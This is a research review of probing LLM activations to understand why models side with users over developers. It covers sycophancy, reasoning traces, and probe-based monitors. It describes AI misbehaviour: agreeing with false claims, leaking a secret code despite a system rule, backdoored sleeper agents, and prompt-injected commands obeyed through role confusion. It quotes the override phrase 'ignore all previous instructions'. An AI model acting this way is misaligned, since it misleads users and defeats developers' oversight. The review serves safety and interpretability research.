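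Their argument also helps diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance. If the margin separates the cases where YES is correct from the others, the threshold is wrong, and anyone who can see the output scores can correct it. If a probe separates them but the margin does not, the model has computed something that its output does not express, and the label "hidden knowledge" fits. If neither separates them, there is no sign of an answer that a linear probe could recover.

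An early sign of this appears in the 2022 results. Burns and colleagues corrected the models' own answers by shifting the threshold so that both answers came up equally often. This raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, about half the distance to their probe's 71.2%. Anyone who compared the probe with the uncorrected answers would have estimated about twice as much hidden knowledge.

The explanation does not apply unchanged to instruction conflicts. Suppose a model chooses between JSON and prose by the margin between an opening brace, which would begin a JSON reply, and a word that would begin a prose reply. The margin is −2 when the developer wants JSON and the user wants prose, and +2 when they swap requests, so the model obeys the user both times. Lowering the threshold to −3 would produce JSON in both cases, even when the developer asked for prose. No single threshold can fix this,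 because the margin is higher when the developer wants prose than when the developer wants JSON. A bias towards one format might therefore explain some failures, but it can't explain why a model consistently follows the user.

For an outcome signal, though, agreement between the scores and the probe would be unsurprising. When the first token settles the format, as a brace usually does, the scores at the end of the prompt contain the forecast by construction. The scores are less informative about constraints such as past tense, which the model satisfies over the whole reply.

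### A monitor may need only a reliable forecast

People who build safeguards can set most of this dispute aside. A barometer helps predict storms without causing them, and a probe could likewise help predict that a model is about to disregard its developer, even if the probe measures nothing the model relies on. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, describes how probes have moved from research into deployment, citing McKenzie and colleagues (2025) on flagging high-stakes interactions and Kramár and colleagues (2026) on monitoring for misuse in production. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes.

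In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that is otherwise strict about the limits of probes, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend this use of them on the grounds that a safety filter is meant for detection and does not have to explain the mechanism. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The researchers took activations from a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction that separated harmful from normal cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

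The same example shows a weakness of the approach. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have told them apart. If so, the probe's accuracy depends little on the word "dangerous", and the probe might miss a sleeper agent whose internal differences are less conspicuous. Anyone who relies on forecasts has to show that they stay accurate on new material, so the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found is a more serious problem here than doubts about whether the model uses the signal.

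Probe verdicts can also change with numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. Khatri varied both settings and found that only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed when probes read the prompt, but 12.9% changed in cases where the altered settings had led the model to generate different text. This is a reason for monitors to take the reading before the answer begins, as was done on Llama-3.1-8B.

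A good forecast also has limited uses. Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for early detection and triage, but not for evaluating a model's alignment or safety.

### What divides the interpretations

Most of these claims can be true together. An unused signal can still forecast behaviour well, and a verdict can be readable in the activations while also appearing, somewhat more faintly, in the output scores. One model may even fit several interpretations at once, with a presence signal that it ignores and an outcome signal that its scores already reveal. The real conflicts concern one signal at a time: the output scores either contain nearly everything the probe finds or they don't, and the model either uses the information or leaves it idle. Applied to a conflict between developer and user, the interpretations make these commitments:

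| Interpretation | What the signal is about | Does it exceed the prompt? | Does it exceed the output scores? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | which side ought to win | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| Decodable but unused | any property of the input or outcome | not necessarily | not necessarily | no |
| Lost at the final choice | which side ought to win | yes | barely | yes, in computing the scores |
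| Reliable forecast | which side will win | only if activations are to be worth reading | only if activations are to be worth reading | not necessarily |

The hidden-knowledge interpretation depends more than the others on what the signal represents. It has no basis if the only signal anyone can find tracks the coming response, though the signal would still be useful as a forecast.

Some conflicts and some wordings nearly always produce the same winner, so a probe may predict the winner using only information already in the prompt. The activations are informative about how the model handles the conflict only to the extent that they improve predictions over a metadata baseline. If they add nothing, a monitor could read the text instead.

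A fair comparison sets a probe against the model's output scores rather than its final answers. A probe almost always looks impressive beside the final answers, because an answer reduces a graded score to a single choice. If the probe does not outperform the scores, it has detected nothing that isn't already available in the output.

Even perfect probe accuracy would not show whether the model uses the signal. That is a causal question, so testing it requires steering or a similar intervention.

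## Do models represent who ought to win and still side with the user?

The strongest claim about user-preferring behaviour is that a model correctly works out internally which instruction should take precedence, then follows the user anyway. Outcome probes cannot test this, so researchers need a signal of which instruction the model judges should take precedence, taken from trials in which it sides with the user. They have looked for similar evidence in how much each instruction influences the reply, in written reasoning, and in the activations of models that agree with false claims. Most results fit the claim, but they also fit simpler explanations in which the model never worked out the correct precedence.

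### Two instructions pulling on the first word

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, the model that sided with the user most consistently in the experiment with 41 conflicts. Zeng added 120,000 prompts to those of Geng and colleagues, with constraints on language, length and keywords. In some prompts, the system message contained one constraint and the user message contained its opposite. In others, the user message contained both and attributed them to parties of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

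Zeng trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response would obey the higher-ranked constraint, the lower-ranked one, or neither. The labels came from the responses, so this is another outcome signal. The probe's AUROC peaked above 0.89 in every setting and rose little after about layer 10 of 32. That figure is less impressive than it looks because Zeng pooled the three classes into a single score, which a probe can raise by learning which outcome is common. If 80% of responses fell into one class, a classifier that ignored the activations and always gave that class a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each would score 0.85.

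Zeng also compared the weights of probes trained on different kinds of conflict. The weights for the social conflicts resembled one another, but the weights for system–user conflicts pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. If the model had a general signal for which party has more authority, the probes would probably have found similar directions. Llama-3.1-8B thus shows little sign of handling the developer's authority the way it handles a CEO's.

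An outcome probe can't show how the two constraints affect the reply, so Zeng added an attribution method. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token in a constraint, Zeng took the vector that each head carried from it to the last position of the prompt, and calculated how much this vector raised or lowered the score of the token the model was about to produce. Adding these amounts over all heads, layers and tokens gives one direct contribution for the system's constraint, *C*<sub>sys</sub>, and one for the user's, *C*<sub>user</sub>. Each constraint's share is its part of the total:

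*S*<sub>sys</sub> = *C*<sub>sys</sub> / (*C*<sub>sys</sub> + *C*<sub>user</sub>),  *S*<sub>user</sub> = *C*<sub>user</sub> / (*C*<sub>sys</sub> + *C*<sub>user</sub>).

The shares always add up to 1, but one of them can be negative:

| *C*<sub>sys</sub> | *C*<sub>user</sub> | System share | User share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the top row, both constraints raise the next token's score. In the other two rows, one raises it and the other lowers it, which Zeng counts as detecting the conflict. In the bottom row, the system's constraint lowers the score by 3 but gets the positive share because the total is also negative. The constraint with the larger effect always gets the larger share, whether it raises or lowers the score.

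The two contributions had opposite signs in 25.61% of system–user conflicts, compared with 16.42% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. The system's constraint had the larger share in only 6.52% of system–user conflicts, while the majority's constraint had the larger share in 71.01% of social ones. When the contributions were opposed, the system's constraint had the positive share 10.92% of the time and the majority's 71.74%. (The paper describes these last two figures as percentages of all prompts, but 71.74% can only be a percentage of the opposed cases, which make up 16.42% of the prompts.)

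Zeng concludes that the model detects system–user conflicts more strongly but fails to resolve them consistently in the system's favour. But the opposed contributions are weak evidence of detection. If the developer asks for English and the user for French, the user's constraint will raise the score of a French opening word and the developer's may well lower it. This can happen without any part of the model comparing or ranking the two instructions. If the model also represented the developer as the one who ought to win, some contributions would have to favour the developer, but they overwhelmingly favour the user, as the replies do.

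The method could still have missed a representation of who ought to win. It counts only what attention heads contribute directly to the first token of the response and leaves out the rest of each layer's computation. A word limit may hardly affect that token. The comparison with social conflicts is also uneven, because both constraints in those conflicts were in the user's message, while in system–user conflicts the system's constraint was further back. That distance may explain some of the system's low share.

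### Correct reasoning and a wrong reply

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer offer a more direct place to look for a judgment about which instruction should win. Kariyappa and Suh divide obedience to the hierarchy into three stages. In the JSON example, the model has to identify the relevant instructions (the developer wants JSON and the user wants prose), resolve the conflict by concluding that the developer's format takes precedence, and realize that conclusion by writing JSON. When a reply breaks the rule, they assign the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Only a failure at the last stage resembles a model acting against its own conclusion, because in the other cases the reasoning never reaches the right one.

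To diagnose failures, they took benchmark conflicts in which the correct side was known and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. A program checked whether each reply complied. When a reply did not, a prompted evaluator received the conflicting messages, the correct ranking, the model's reasoning and its reply, and judged whether the reasoning had identified the instructions and resolved the conflict correctly. The diagnosis therefore depends on how well the evaluator read the reasoning and how well the reasoning reflects what the model computed.

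The results varied by model and task. In conflicts over format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved them wrongly when the instructions were adjacent. As the distance between them grew, its reasoning more often omitted or misstated the developer's instruction. Gemma-4-31B shifted towards the same kind of failure, though it failed less often overall. In those cases, the reasoning contained no correct verdict for the reply to contradict.

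Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently on safety conflicts, where the system message instructed the model to protect a secret or refuse access. Most of its failures there were failures of realization. Kariyappa and Suh give one safety example without naming the model. The system message contained a made-up access code and an instruction not to include it in the reply. The user asked the model to restate its instructions in another form. The model's reasoning included the rule against revealing the code, but its reply contained the code.

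This is the clearest case so far of a model reaching the right conclusion and then acting against it, which could have happened in at least two ways. The model could have given the user's request precedence despite its reasoning. Or it could have tried to obey the rule and failed, because restating the instructions faithfully meant repeating the line with the code. A developer would want to fix both problems, but only the first fits the idea that the user's request overrode the model's conclusion.

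Kariyappa and Suh also tested whether Gemma-4-31B could recognise the conflict in the English-or-French task, where its compliance had fallen from 61.7% to 0% as the conversation grew longer. In separate runs, they asked it whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. Its answers stayed almost perfect even at the conversation length where it never complied. It was similarly accurate when they showed it its own reply and asked whether the reply broke a rule.

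So Gemma-4-31B could still find the developer's instruction at that distance when prompted to look for it. But the question helped by directing the model to search for a higher-priority instruction, and the prompt for checking replies also stated that system instructions take priority over user messages. The runs in which the model answered in French contained no such prompt. Without one, the model may not have registered the conflict.

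Written traces also differ from activations. Kariyappa and Suh treat traces as diagnostic evidence but caution that they are not an infallible record of the model's computation. A model could write a correct conclusion that has little effect on its reply, or represent a conclusion in its activations without ever writing it. To connect the two, researchers could train a precedence probe on short conversations and apply it to the long ones where Gemma-4-31B answers in French. If the probe's output still favoured the developer there, it would support the strong claim in a way that prompted answers cannot.

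### Models that agree with false claims

Questions of fact allow a cleaner test, because the correct answer determines which side should win. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. To test decisively whether a precedence signal survives sycophancy, researchers would train a probe to identify correct answers on questions where the user expresses no opinion, then apply it to questions where the user endorses a wrong answer and the model agrees. If the probe still picked the correct answer, the signal would have survived.

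Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, came close to testing this without training a probe. They gave seven small models, each from a different family, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the wrong options was correct. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

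They then examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the *logit lens*, a technique that applies a model's final scoring weights to the activations of earlier layers. It estimates which answer the model would give if processing stopped at that layer. From the scores *l* of the four options, Wang and colleagues computed a decision score for each option *x*:

*DS*(*x*) = (*l*<sub>*x*</sub> − *l*<sub>min</sub>) / (*l*<sub>max</sub> − *l*<sub>min</sub>).

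If the options score 6, 4, 3 and 2, their decision scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The top option always gets 1, even if its lead is small.

In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct option nor the user's option stood out. When the prompt contained no user opinion, a preference for the correct option developed in the middle and later layers. When the user gave an opinion, the preference moved towards the user's option from about layer 16, and the user's influence dominated by layer 19. In that case, the model did not form a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

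Wang and colleagues say that the user's opinion prevents the preference for the correct answer from emerging. This fits their data better than their other description, used in the title and elsewhere, of an override of learned knowledge. On this account, the model's computation changes once the user's opinion starts to matter, rather than the model resolving the question correctly and then discarding the result.

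A trained probe might still have found the correct answer, because it can use any direction in the activations, while the logit lens detects only information that already lines up with the model's output weights. Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion, which lowered or raised how often the models agreed with the user. In Llama they swapped them at layer 32, the last one, where the activations are a single step away from the answer, so the result provides little evidence about how the preference formed.

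Other researchers have trained probes on sycophantic replies, but with labels that don't record who ought to win. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and then expressed doubt about each answer. Gemma changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of all questions and corrected a wrong answer on 11%. The probe's label recorded whether a model with a correct first answer gave in, and on Gemma's residual stream the probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15.

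That accuracy is for detecting the outcome, which is whether the model gives in. The example conversations that Genadi and colleagues contrast include the second answer, so a probe may succeed partly by recognising a retraction in the text. Their most relevant finding is that the direction for giving in overlapped only slightly with directions that earlier researchers had associated with truthful answers. We would expect much more overlap if sycophancy were simply a weakening of the truth signal. The limited overlap is consistent with a truth signal that persists while the model gives in, but their probe does not measure one.

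In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions, using Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their conversations, the assistant first corrected a false claim or declined to take a side, and the user then pushed back. GPT-5 labelled each final reply as sycophantic or not, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of these labels. The probes read the activations at the token that ends the reply:

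| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The probe trained on Gemma's factual replies worked almost as well on opinions as a probe trained on opinions. Opinions have no correct answer for the model to abandon, so the factual probe must mainly detect that the model has given in. In Llama, the factual probe transferred poorly. It may have picked up something specific to factual disputes, possibly including whether the claim is true, but Baez and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences between their datasets probably remain.

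Conversations with pushback also have a drawback for testing whether a correct answer survives in the model's internal representations. The assistant has already stated that answer, or at least corrected the user's error, so a probe that recovered it could just be recovering the model's own previous message. Wang and colleagues avoided this by putting the user's opinion before the first answer.

The same question arises with models that reason at length. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports predictions of how strongly such models lean towards the user, using activations at the ends of sentences in their reasoning. The target was

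log [ *P*(correct answer) / *P*(user's wrong answer) ].

A negative log ratio means that the model leans towards the user. For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the user's answer 0.6, the log ratio is log(1/3), or about −1.1. A check for the word "user" in the reasoning predicted sycophancy with only 50–56% accuracy, so that word doesn't explain the probes' success. The paper suggests that the probes may detect active suppression of the correct answer. But the ratio measures only how strongly the outcome favours one answer over the other, so it would fall in the same way whether the model suppressed a correct answer or never formed one.

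*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better-designed dataset. A user who claims to be a professor states a belief about a matter of fact, such as a city, a translation or a company, and asks what the model believes. The reply is labelled "sycophantic" only when it agrees with a false statement. The "candid" class includes replies that agree with true statements. These read just like sycophantic replies, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement alone.

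Even here, the overall score could mislead, because only 29% of the candid examples are genuine agreements. A probe that detected only agreement would correctly classify every sycophantic reply and the 71% of candid replies that disagree with the user. It would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.855 without any information about truth. Accuracy on genuine agreements is the informative measure, because such a probe would misclassify all of them.

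The dataset reuses material from Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025). According to Baez and colleagues, that study found separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could steer each behaviour independently. This is closer to evidence of a surviving precedence signal than results from probes trained on whether the model gave in. If activations differ between agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood, some information that correlates with truth remains while the model agrees. That information might be an assessment of the claim, or it might only reflect how familiar the statement is.

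### Agreement as ordinary updating

A more basic objection is that a model that agrees with the user may be updating on new information, not overriding its own internal judgment. When a user says that the answer is B, the model may change its answer because it gives that statement too much weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes this argument. Models need to revise their answers when a document or a tool supplies a missing fact. On this view, factual sycophancy is the same process applied to weak evidence.

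They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on questions the models answered correctly on their own, attributing a plausible wrong answer to various sources. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible external source than when it came from the user. The better a source's stated record of accuracy, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a source presented as more trustworthy backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. A model disposed mainly to please the user would probably do the opposite.

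In another test, they told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This counts against the idea that the models had a different answer and withheld it for the user's sake. It is weaker evidence about how the behaviour arose, because if developers had instilled a habit of agreement by rewarding user approval, that habit could persist when no user is watching.

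An unsupported claim also moved the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Wang and colleagues similarly found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe", by 13.6% on average. Some deference to the user therefore remains after accounting for the general tendency to update.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether deferring to users and accepting corrections from credible sources depend on the same weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they used examples of deference to users to select 1,000 weights, out of billions, and set them to zero. Both models then deferred to users less, and their performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to the original. But they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, although the selection had used no examples of such corrections. When the researchers selected weights using only updates from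 reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of deference gave an overlap of 70–85%. The two behaviours therefore share some, but not all, of the weights they depend on.

If a model has updated on the user's claim, its activations should come to favour the user's answer, so giving that answer would not contradict a correct internal verdict. The logit-lens results on Llama and Qwen are consistent with this. The argument applies only partly to conflicts between instructions, because a user's statement about a fact is some evidence about that fact, but a request for prose is no evidence that the developer has stopped wanting JSON. An exception is a user message claiming that the system instructions have changed, one of the five user styles in the experiment with 41 conflicts. A model that accepts such a claim has a reason to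 follow the user, even if it is a bad one.

### Mistaking the source of a text

A model can also apply the hierarchy correctly but obey the wrong party because it mistakes where a text came from. In a chat, markers called tags show whether a passage comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source largely from other cues, such as style. Prompt injection means placing commands in low-ranked material, such as a web page, in the hope that a model will obey them. If the model mistakes such a command for the user's, obeying it violates the developer's hierarchy but is consistent with the model's own ranking of the sources.

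To measure how models represent the source of a text, Ye and colleagues trained *role probes*. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. A linear probe then learned to predict the role from the activation at each token. Since the same passages appeared in every role, the probe had to rely on the effect of the tags rather than on content or style. They call the probability it assigns to the user role "Userness", and define "Systemness" and the others similarly.

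They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they put user-written text inside tool tags, its average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%. Although the probes had learned only from tags, they responded more to how the text sounded than to the tags around it. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags.

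Systemness declined steadily the later a token came in the text, and inserting system tags made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains why instructions lose priority in long system messages. A model may barely represent a developer's rule near the end of a long message as the developer's. If a user's instruction conflicted with that rule, the model would treat the two as similar in rank, and following the user would not mean overriding a ranking it had applied. Kariyappa and Suh's scheme would count this as a failure to resolve the conflict, because that category includes assigning an instruction to the wrong source.

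Ye and colleagues go further and claim that role confusion causes models to obey injected commands. In 1,000 trials, they kept the wording of a command fixed and varied only the text around it. Models obeyed the command 2% of the time when its Userness was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest. They measured Userness with probes before the model replied, so the reply can't have caused the readings.

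Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated parts of the work with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. The main effects had the same direction but not exactly the same size. Mogford questioned the causal claim and compared the role probe to a thermometer, which can identify sick people, though cooling it does not cure them. Style could affect both the probe's reading and the model's compliance, without the perceived role having any influence of its own.

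Two attempts to settle this failed. Mogford first steered the activations along the probe's direction for 16 harmful requests, which changed the probe's readings but hardly changed the model's behaviour. Steering along a direction built to separate obeyed requests from refused ones also barely changed behaviour, so the method may have been too weak to detect a real effect. Mogford then replaced the activations of text that the model tended to obey with those of a reworded version. The success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much.

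Two other observations made Mogford lean towards the view that the role probe measures something that accompanies obedience but does not cause it. About 95% of the difference in activations between the original and reworded texts lay outside the directions that the probe used. And among texts of the same style, the probe no longer predicted which ones the model would obey. These results come from one model and few requests, and Mogford leaves the question open.

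Ye replied that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of perceived role, not the cause, and that the paper's causal argument rests on the trials with a fixed command. Ye argued that any hidden common cause in those trials would have to vary with the real tags, respond to the surrounding text and influence compliance, and that such a factor would be perceived role or part of it. This argument uses the surrounding text as an instrumental variable, a method economists use when they cannot manipulate a cause directly. It assumes that the surrounding text affects compliance only through perceived role, which would be false if some texts also made the command seem more urgent or more legitimate. Ye conceded that the trials with reworded text are harder to defend, because rewording changes many things at once.

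The dispute does not undermine the measurements of role, which matter most for the strong claim. Even if perceived role has no causal influence, a researcher cannot assume that a model attributes an instruction to the developer just because the tags do. Of the models in the experiment with 41 conflicts, Ye and colleagues probed only gpt-oss-20b, which respected the hierarchy there. The system instructions in that experiment were short and came first, so position and tags pointed to the same source. They did not probe Llama-3.1-8B, which had a negative System Authority Delta. A complete failure to distinguish system instructions from user instructions would not predict a negative value, though the wording of some user messages may explain part of it.

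Researchers could check this by applying a role probe to the developer's instruction on trials that the user wins. If the probe classifies the instruction's tokens as user text, the model's confusion about the source could explain why the user won. If it classifies them as system text, the model has represented the source correctly, and a precedence probe on the same trials could show whether the model also represents that source as having priority.

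## Does the probe read a decision or the prompt?

The outcome probe on Llama-3.1-8B reads activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Those activations depend only on the prompt and the model's fixed weights, so in one sense the probe can only be reading the prompt. The useful test is whether a much simpler method could make the same forecast from the prompt.

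### Predicting the winner without activations

Balp-Straffon and colleagues balanced the two outcomes in their probing data, so guessing scores 0.5. But the outcomes can still be uneven within individual conflicts. If a model follows the developer in many trials of one conflict and in almost none of another, a classifier that recognises the conflict will do much better than guessing. A classifier can also rely on wording. When the user told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore all previous instructions, its compliance rate was at most 0.02 under every system style, so that phrase alone almost always predicts the outcome.

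Their metadata baseline measures how far such knowledge goes. It is a logistic regression with 52 inputs, each of them 0 or 1. There are 41 inputs for the conflict, five for the system style, five for the user style and one for the direction, which records which of the two instructions is in the system message. Each trial gets the score

*z* = *b* + *α*<sub>conflict</sub> + *β*<sub>system style</sub> + *γ*<sub>user style</sub> + *δ* · [direction is forward],

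where the bracket is 1 for forward trials and 0 for reversed ones. Logistic regression converts this score into a probability that the system wins. On Llama this classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.800, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between conflicts. They therefore compare their probes with this baseline and not with chance:

| Model | Metadata baseline | Gain of the best probe | Text the model had processed by then |
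|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.800 | 17 points | the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 20 points | the prompt and the reply |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.770 | 16 points | the prompt and one generated token |

The shuffled-label control cannot replace this comparison, because the metadata baseline would pass it too. Shuffling breaks the link between the conflict and the winner, so the baseline's accuracy would fall to about 0.5, as the probe's did.

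Only the gain on Llama is clearly a gain in forecasting. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe read the model's internal state at the end of the reply, so a fair baseline would also have to include the text of that reply. The same applies to gpt-oss-20b if its first generated token was already part of the answer.

### Constraint combined with direction

The baseline adds separate effects, with one weight for each conflict and a single weight for direction that all the conflicts share. The published formula has no term for a particular conflict in a particular direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues do not discuss this omission, and the argument below is an inference from their formula.

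The omission matters if a model prefers certain formats no matter who asks for them. Take two of the 41 conflicts and an imaginary model that always writes in English and always uses normal capitalisation:

| Conflict | Direction | System asks for | User asks for | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or Spanish | forward | English | Spanish | system |
| English or Spanish | reversed | Spanish | English | user |
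| All capitals or normal | forward | all capitals | normal | user |
| All capitals or normal | reversed | normal | all capitals | system |

A single direction weight cannot favour both the system in forward trials of the language conflict and the user in forward trials of the capitals conflict, as classifying every row correctly would require. With 100 trials per row, the system wins half the trials of each conflict and half the trials in each direction. Logistic regression therefore sets every weight to zero, gives each trial a probability of 0.5, and scores 50%, although weights chosen by hand could get three rows right. A table that stores the usual winner of each combination also uses no activations, but it scores 100%.

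A preference for particular formats can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user, but it could explain many of the exceptions, which the probe is meant to identify. Consider a hypothetical set of five conflicts, each with 100 trials in each direction. The model follows the developer in only 50 forward trials of one conflict and 50 reversed trials of another, for a compliance rate of 0.10. An additive baseline can only predict "system" for every trial of both conflicts. It finds all 100 system trials but misclassifies 300 of the 900 user trials, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A table of conflict and direction combinations predicts "system" only for the two combinations in which the model ever follows the developer. It also finds all 100 system trials but misclassifies only 100 user trials, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. This 11-point gain requires no activations. Because the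 numbers are invented, they show only that a better baseline could close much of the gap, and the real gap may remain.

Real models do have such preferences. Geng and colleagues found that models have strong inherent preferences between conflicting formatting instructions, regardless of which message each instruction came from. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines prompts in which two personas of equal authority want incompatible things. In 45% of the responses, the model followed one persona and dropped the other. It followed persona A in 52% of these cases and persona B in 48%, but for individual pairs of demands it consistently favoured one side across models and prompts. A classifier could therefore predict the model's choice much better from the pair of demands than from persona A's slight overall lead.

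A stronger baseline would be easy to build. Balp-Straffon and colleagues already chart the compliance rate for each of the 82 combinations of conflict and direction. The logistic-regression probe used 5,000 trials, or about 61 per combination on average, which is enough to estimate those rates reasonably well. Adding the 25 pairings of styles would give 2,050 cells with two or three trials each, too few to give reliable rates, so a baseline with selected interaction terms would work better than a full table.

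How the team divided the trials matters for the same reason. For logistic regression, they used five-fold stratified cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every trial has been tested. Stratifying keeps the share of each outcome constant across the folds, but it doesn't keep any conflict out of training. If the folds were otherwise random, the same 82 combinations appeared in both training and testing, and the probe could have scored higher by learning which side usually wins each one. The project's code would show how the team divided the trials and whether any version of the baseline had combined terms.

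Random splits can make a probe look much better than it is. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 29 public datasets. With random folds, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out one whole dataset at a time, five types of probe had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%. An equivalent test for instruction conflicts would hold out whole conflicts.

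Another result suggests that the prompt alone could explain much of the probes' accuracy. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes at the last token of the system message in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, and they report that accuracy remained high when they trained and tested at the same position. At that point the model has not processed the user's message, so there is no conflict for it to resolve. If the high scores include this position, as their description implies, the probe there must be using the developer's instruction and its style. An instruction to write in all capital letters occurs in only one of the 41 conflicts and in only one direction, so recognising it identifies the specific combination, which the additive baseline leaves out. Accuracy at this position would be a better estimate than 0.75 or 0.77 of how well the prompt alone predicts the outcome, even though the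 probe there has no access to the user's style.

### Transfer to other conflicts and positions

A probe that detects a general decision for the developer or the user should work on kinds of conflict it did not train on. The 41 conflicts fall into categories such as output language, formatting and tone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained the covariance-corrected probe on one category and tested it on the others:

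| Model | Same category, mean | Other categories, mean | Other categories, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.39–0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.67 |

On average, a probe trained on another category does no better than guessing on Qwen and slightly better than guessing on gpt-oss-20b. Scores within a category are also surprisingly low, given that the pooled probe exceeded 0.9 on the same models. This may be because a probe for one category has fewer trials to learn from, and the covariance correction is unreliable when there are few trials compared with the thousands of numbers in each activation. The pooled probe may also get much of its accuracy from telling different kinds of conflict apart. The researchers could test this by training the pooled probe on equally few trials. If the shortage of trials explains the difference, the pooled probe's accuracy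 would drop to a similar level.

Poor transfer can also come from a misplaced threshold, which Villuri and colleagues found in a model's answers. If something unrelated to the outcome raises every score in another category, the probe may label every trial "system" and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even though it ranks the trials perfectly. Also reporting the AUROC would expose this. A shift cannot explain the lowest accuracy on Qwen, 0.39, because the probe was wrong more often than right. Chance variation might explain it, but the researchers describe the pattern of transfer as structured and not uniformly random, so some categories may use partly reversed directions.

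The model may contain many local signals. It might settle a conflict over language where it selects a language, and a conflict over tone where it selects a tone, with no common place where it decides between the developer and the user. Each probe would then detect a real decision of one kind. Alternatively, each probe may recognise particular instructions and have learned which side usually wins with them. These cues would not transfer either, because a probe learns nothing about contractions from instructions about Spanish. This second explanation fits a reversed score especially well, because a probe that has learned that the developer wins when asking for the plainer format will be wrong in a category where the model prefers the more elaborate one.

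Failed transfer is consistent with a probe that reads a local signal of the winner and with one that reads only a cue identifying the instructions. Testing within a single conflict and direction could separate the two, provided that the winner varies from trial to trial. A local signal should still predict the winner. A cue that identifies only the instructions would be the same in every trial, so a probe based on it would score 0.5.

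Swapping the positions of the two sides gives further evidence about what a signal follows. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) does this with models that receive two contradictory documents. An internal readout averaged −1.3 when the answer followed the document in the first position and +5.0 when it followed the one in the second. After the researchers swapped the documents, the averages were −0.6 and +4.1, so the readout followed the position of the chosen document and not its content. The instruction conflicts already exist in both directions, so a researcher could train a probe on the forward trials of one conflict and test it on the reversed trials. The probe should keep working if it detects "the developer will win". If it detects "the reply will be in JSON", its accuracy should fall well below 0.5, because JSON means a win for the developer in one direction and for the user in the other.

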